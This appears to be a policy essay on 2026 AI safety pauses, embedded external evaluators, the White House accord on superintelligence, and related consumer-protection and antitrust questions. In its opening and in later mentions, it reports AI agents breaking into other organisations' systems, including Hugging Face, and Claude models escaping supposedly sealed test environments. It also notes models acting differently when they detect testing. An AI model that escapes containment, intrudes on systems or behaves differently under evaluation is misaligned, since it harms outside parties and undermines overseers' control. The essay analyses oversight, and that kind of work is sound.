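In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, but by the end of that summer both Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped some work for safety reasons. During testing by the two companies, AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves, had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Claude models also got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into real systems elsewhere, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

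### What the companies stopped

Several of the pauses concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI described its main August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's September pause. Reuters reported the earliest pause and later relayed a *Wall Street Journal* story about a shelved release.

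| Made public (2026) | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI | Internal work on GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, that did not meet stricter controls | No fixed period |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
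| 31 August | Anthropic | External cybersecurity evaluations, and its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks for the environments |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |

In October Anthropic also disclosed that it would delay training its next model. OpenAI set no end date for its September pause. By mid-November METR was due to study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI had therefore probably resumed large-scale training or was about to, unless METR planned to examine an earlier run.

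### Why they stopped

Anthropic's safety policy no longer required it to pause except under two conditions about competitors. Anthropic cited neither, so it did more than it had promised. OpenAI's case is less clear, because its framework still gave conditions for halting development, and the company had said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its highest level of cyber capability. OpenAI may have been following the framework in some of its August pauses.

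The August pauses were also limited in scope and required fairly little sacrifice. OpenAI started its largest run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September, as AFP reported. The September pause is better evidence of restraint because it had no end date. OpenAI gave up a planned release that month too, even though no rival had promised to do the same.

Security concerns probably explain what the two companies chose to pause. Both stopped the kinds of training and testing in which agents had misbehaved or seemed likely to. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have done something more visible, such as withdrawing a popular product for a week.

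They also had legal reasons to stop. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, in which the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying its agents acted autonomously. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares, warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A second break-in would look much worse in court than the first if the company had carried on as before. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents, but the suit came too late to have caused the pauses.

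Pressure from staff seems to have mattered less, at least at OpenAI. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that the company ignored employees' security concerns months before the break-in, which suggests that their warnings alone were not enough to make it act. Federal regulation was also a weak threat, since President Trump opposed it. Still, the incidents gave the companies' lawyers, employees, customers and investors reason to worry at the same time, so the timing of the pauses doesn't show how much each group influenced them.

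Whatever the mixture, the pauses show that a developer may stop work without having promised to, but not that it would stop when the danger is only predicted. In each case the company had seen its agents misbehave or had worrying test results, whereas the old pause commitments were meant to take effect before anything went wrong.

### From "pace the frontier" to embedded evaluators

In July 2026 senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, a situation close to a prisoner's dilemma. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

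Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar case on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to embedding the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same commitment that day.

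An embedded evaluator works inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as well as its models, so an evaluator may need to know, for example, whether the company monitors every model it uses internally. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

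Anthropic acted first, naming the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. It then announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. But Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. METR is a non-profit and a safer choice in this respect, though Anthropic has already redacted much of the evidence behind one of METR's reports.

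In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they had lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But one of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that is true, evaluators who depend on conversations with staff will learn less.

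On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will place six people inside the company for four months to study whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them under control.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, to find out how well they capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.
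- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it finds.

The access is deep but limited. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says Apollo's staff may examine agreed claims about particular models over set periods, and may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has authorised. OpenAI can withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, but not to avoid embarrassment. Apollo may publish its own conclusions, though OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence Apollo includes. However, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that the group may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This should at least help readers tell whether Apollo found no problem or lacked the access to find one.

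Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this falls short of what Altman promised, because the evaluators do not have an employee's access. OpenAI said that the agreements supported its commitments under the White House accord, which it had signed on 29 September, but did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator, so OpenAI can plausibly claim to be keeping it. A weaker promise can thus replace a stronger one that nobody has amended or renounced. But OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase, and it may widen the access later.

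Neither company has yet shown that an evaluator's findings can change what it does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations "may not amount to much" if they have little influence on development decisions.

### What the accord requires

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (which some reports call SpaceX or SpaceXAI). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of its terms. Each company promises to:

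1. run "robust internal controls" during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that its models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways
2. empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
4. designate an independent committee of its board to oversee this work and receive the reports

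The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. They wrote that they were committed to these steps "regardless of whether this is required of companies", and that it might make sense to make them law as the technology develops. The accord commits no one to pause or slow down, although Amodei had called for a slower pace less than three weeks earlier.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The accord appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Companies can therefore hire different auditors to check different controls in different ways.

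In October Trump created a task force on AI, which adopted its charter that month, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. On 3 December its members met the companies and announced the first deadlines, which the broadcaster CNA listed:

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed its internal team, hired an external auditor, and announced a process for putting its controls in place |
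| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and held a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. The dates make it easier to notice a failure, but the White House said only that the companies "will aim to" hold the committee meetings by the end of January, so a company that missed that date could say it had tried.

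### How it differs from the 2023 commitments

The accord covers fewer companies and fewer subjects than the commitments developers made to the Biden White House. It has six signatories, while the earlier commitments had sixteen by July 2024. Amazon, Microsoft and Apple are among those missing. But the accord includes xAI, which never signed the earlier commitments. It also applies to models during training, when some of the 2026 incidents occurred.

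| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can check | Whatever each company publishes | Whether the team, auditor and committee exist by the deadlines |
| Who judges compliance | Nobody in particular | An auditor the company hires and a committee of its own board |
| Penalty in the text | None | None |

Wang and colleagues needed 30 questions and a good deal of judgement to score the 2023 commitments. An outsider could check most of the accord's deadlines with a few yes-or-no questions, but would learn less about safety, because a company could appoint a weak auditor, give it little to examine and still meet the deadline. The auditor also reports to the board committee, whereas the 2023 commitments required public reports.

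A board committee is still a useful addition. At the Peach Bottom nuclear plant, INPO's criticism seems to have had little effect until it reached the board. Under the accord, auditors should be able to reach directors without waiting for a crisis. But directors answer to shareholders, and the accord does not specify what a committee should do if fixing a problem means giving up a profitable release.

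In Downs and colleagues' terms, the accord looks shallow for some signatories. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that many developers already have internal safety teams. Anthropic and OpenAI had also brought in outside evaluators weeks before the government set a deadline for doing so. If all six companies meet the deadlines, their compliance will therefore be better evidence about the others, particularly xAI, which has a poor record of publishing its safety plans on time.

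### Can a broken promise count as deception?

A company that breaks the accord may also break the law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection and competition law, can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

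The FTC has used this power against companies that broke promises about privacy. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep their information private and then sharing it. Facebook settled without paying a fine, but accepted an order about its future conduct that exposed it to large penalties for violations. When the FTC later accused it of violating that order, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion.

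An AI developer could face the same treatment. If its website says an independent auditor checks its safety controls, and it has not hired one, it has made a false statement of fact that a business choosing between chatbots might well care about. The FTC would find it much harder to bring a case over a promise of "robust" controls, because it would first have to show what consumers took the word to mean. It would also have to show that the claim mattered to them, but those most at risk from a rogue agent may be outsiders like Hugging Face that never relied on the developer's promise.

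Deception law also treats breach, amendment and exit very differently. It can punish a company that leaves a promise on its website while ignoring it in practice. A company that openly deletes the promise first is mostly safe from liability for its later conduct. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their promises accurate, but they can do this by promising less.

On 30 September an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face incident, so that disclosure cannot have prompted it. By early December the FTC had apparently not accused any of the developers of deception.

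The FTC is also in an awkward position because its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the four leaders of the task force putting the accord into practice. He could use what he learns there to hold companies to their word, but an administration that has praised their "self-policing" may not want to show that it failed. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he left out the FTC. State officials may be less reluctant, as California's suit against OpenAI suggests.

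### Why rivals may not simply agree to slow down

Antitrust law allows a developer to pause on its own but may forbid it from agreeing with competitors to pause. Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down, which made the subscriptions less valuable. They cite as evidence the July statement, the essay, and the public replies in which Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the essay.

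The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, which courts distinguish from rivals independently doing the same thing. A public essay and some approving posts are weak evidence of one, especially since they set no limits on anyone's training. The July statement is even weaker evidence, because employees signed it and may not have spoken for their companies. Even if there was an agreement, the plaintiffs would need to estimate how much better their chatbots would have been without it.

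A real agreement to slow down would be much riskier, even if the companies had good motives. An agreement to delay new technology can be an antitrust matter. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. The AI companies would answer that, unlike the accused carmakers, they wanted to make their products safer, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the court held that they could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was unsafe.

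The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone. They call an agreement a "shortcut" that replaces "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". But if the employees who signed the July statement were right about competitive pressure, the market discourages companies from slowing down alone. The 2026 pauses suggest that companies can sometimes resist this pressure for weeks, or perhaps months. We can infer little from them about whether a company would hold back for a year while its rivals moved ahead.

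Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal rules but did not need an exemption to get started, according to Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A company can admit evaluators without an exemption because it doesn't have to consult anyone, but companies would need one to set a common limit on training. The Trump administration rejected the idea, and the president called the danger of an AI takeover a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

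A waiver from the administration would give limited protection. The Justice Department can say it does not intend to challenge a plan, but customers can still sue under antitrust law and, if they win, recover three times their losses. Only Congress could reliably remove that risk. Crowell & Moring warn that the regular meetings the accord calls for may also raise antitrust concerns, and the president's signature does not exempt them from antitrust law.

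Regulation would avoid most of the problem, since companies that slow down because a law requires it are not conspiring. The plaintiffs accept that the companies may ask Congress or the White House for rules, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which, much like the accord, would cover risk management, corporate governance and outside evaluation.

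Until Congress acts, published evaluations could give Anthropic and OpenAI some of the assurance an agreement would, without either having to promise the other anything. METR now has people examining both companies. If it reported that each had strong safeguards, each would have more reason to trust the other, and Anthropic would have some of the evidence about competitors that its own conditions for a delay require. But this would work only if the reports contained enough evidence to convince a rival, and both companies have kept some control over what evidence the evaluators can publish.
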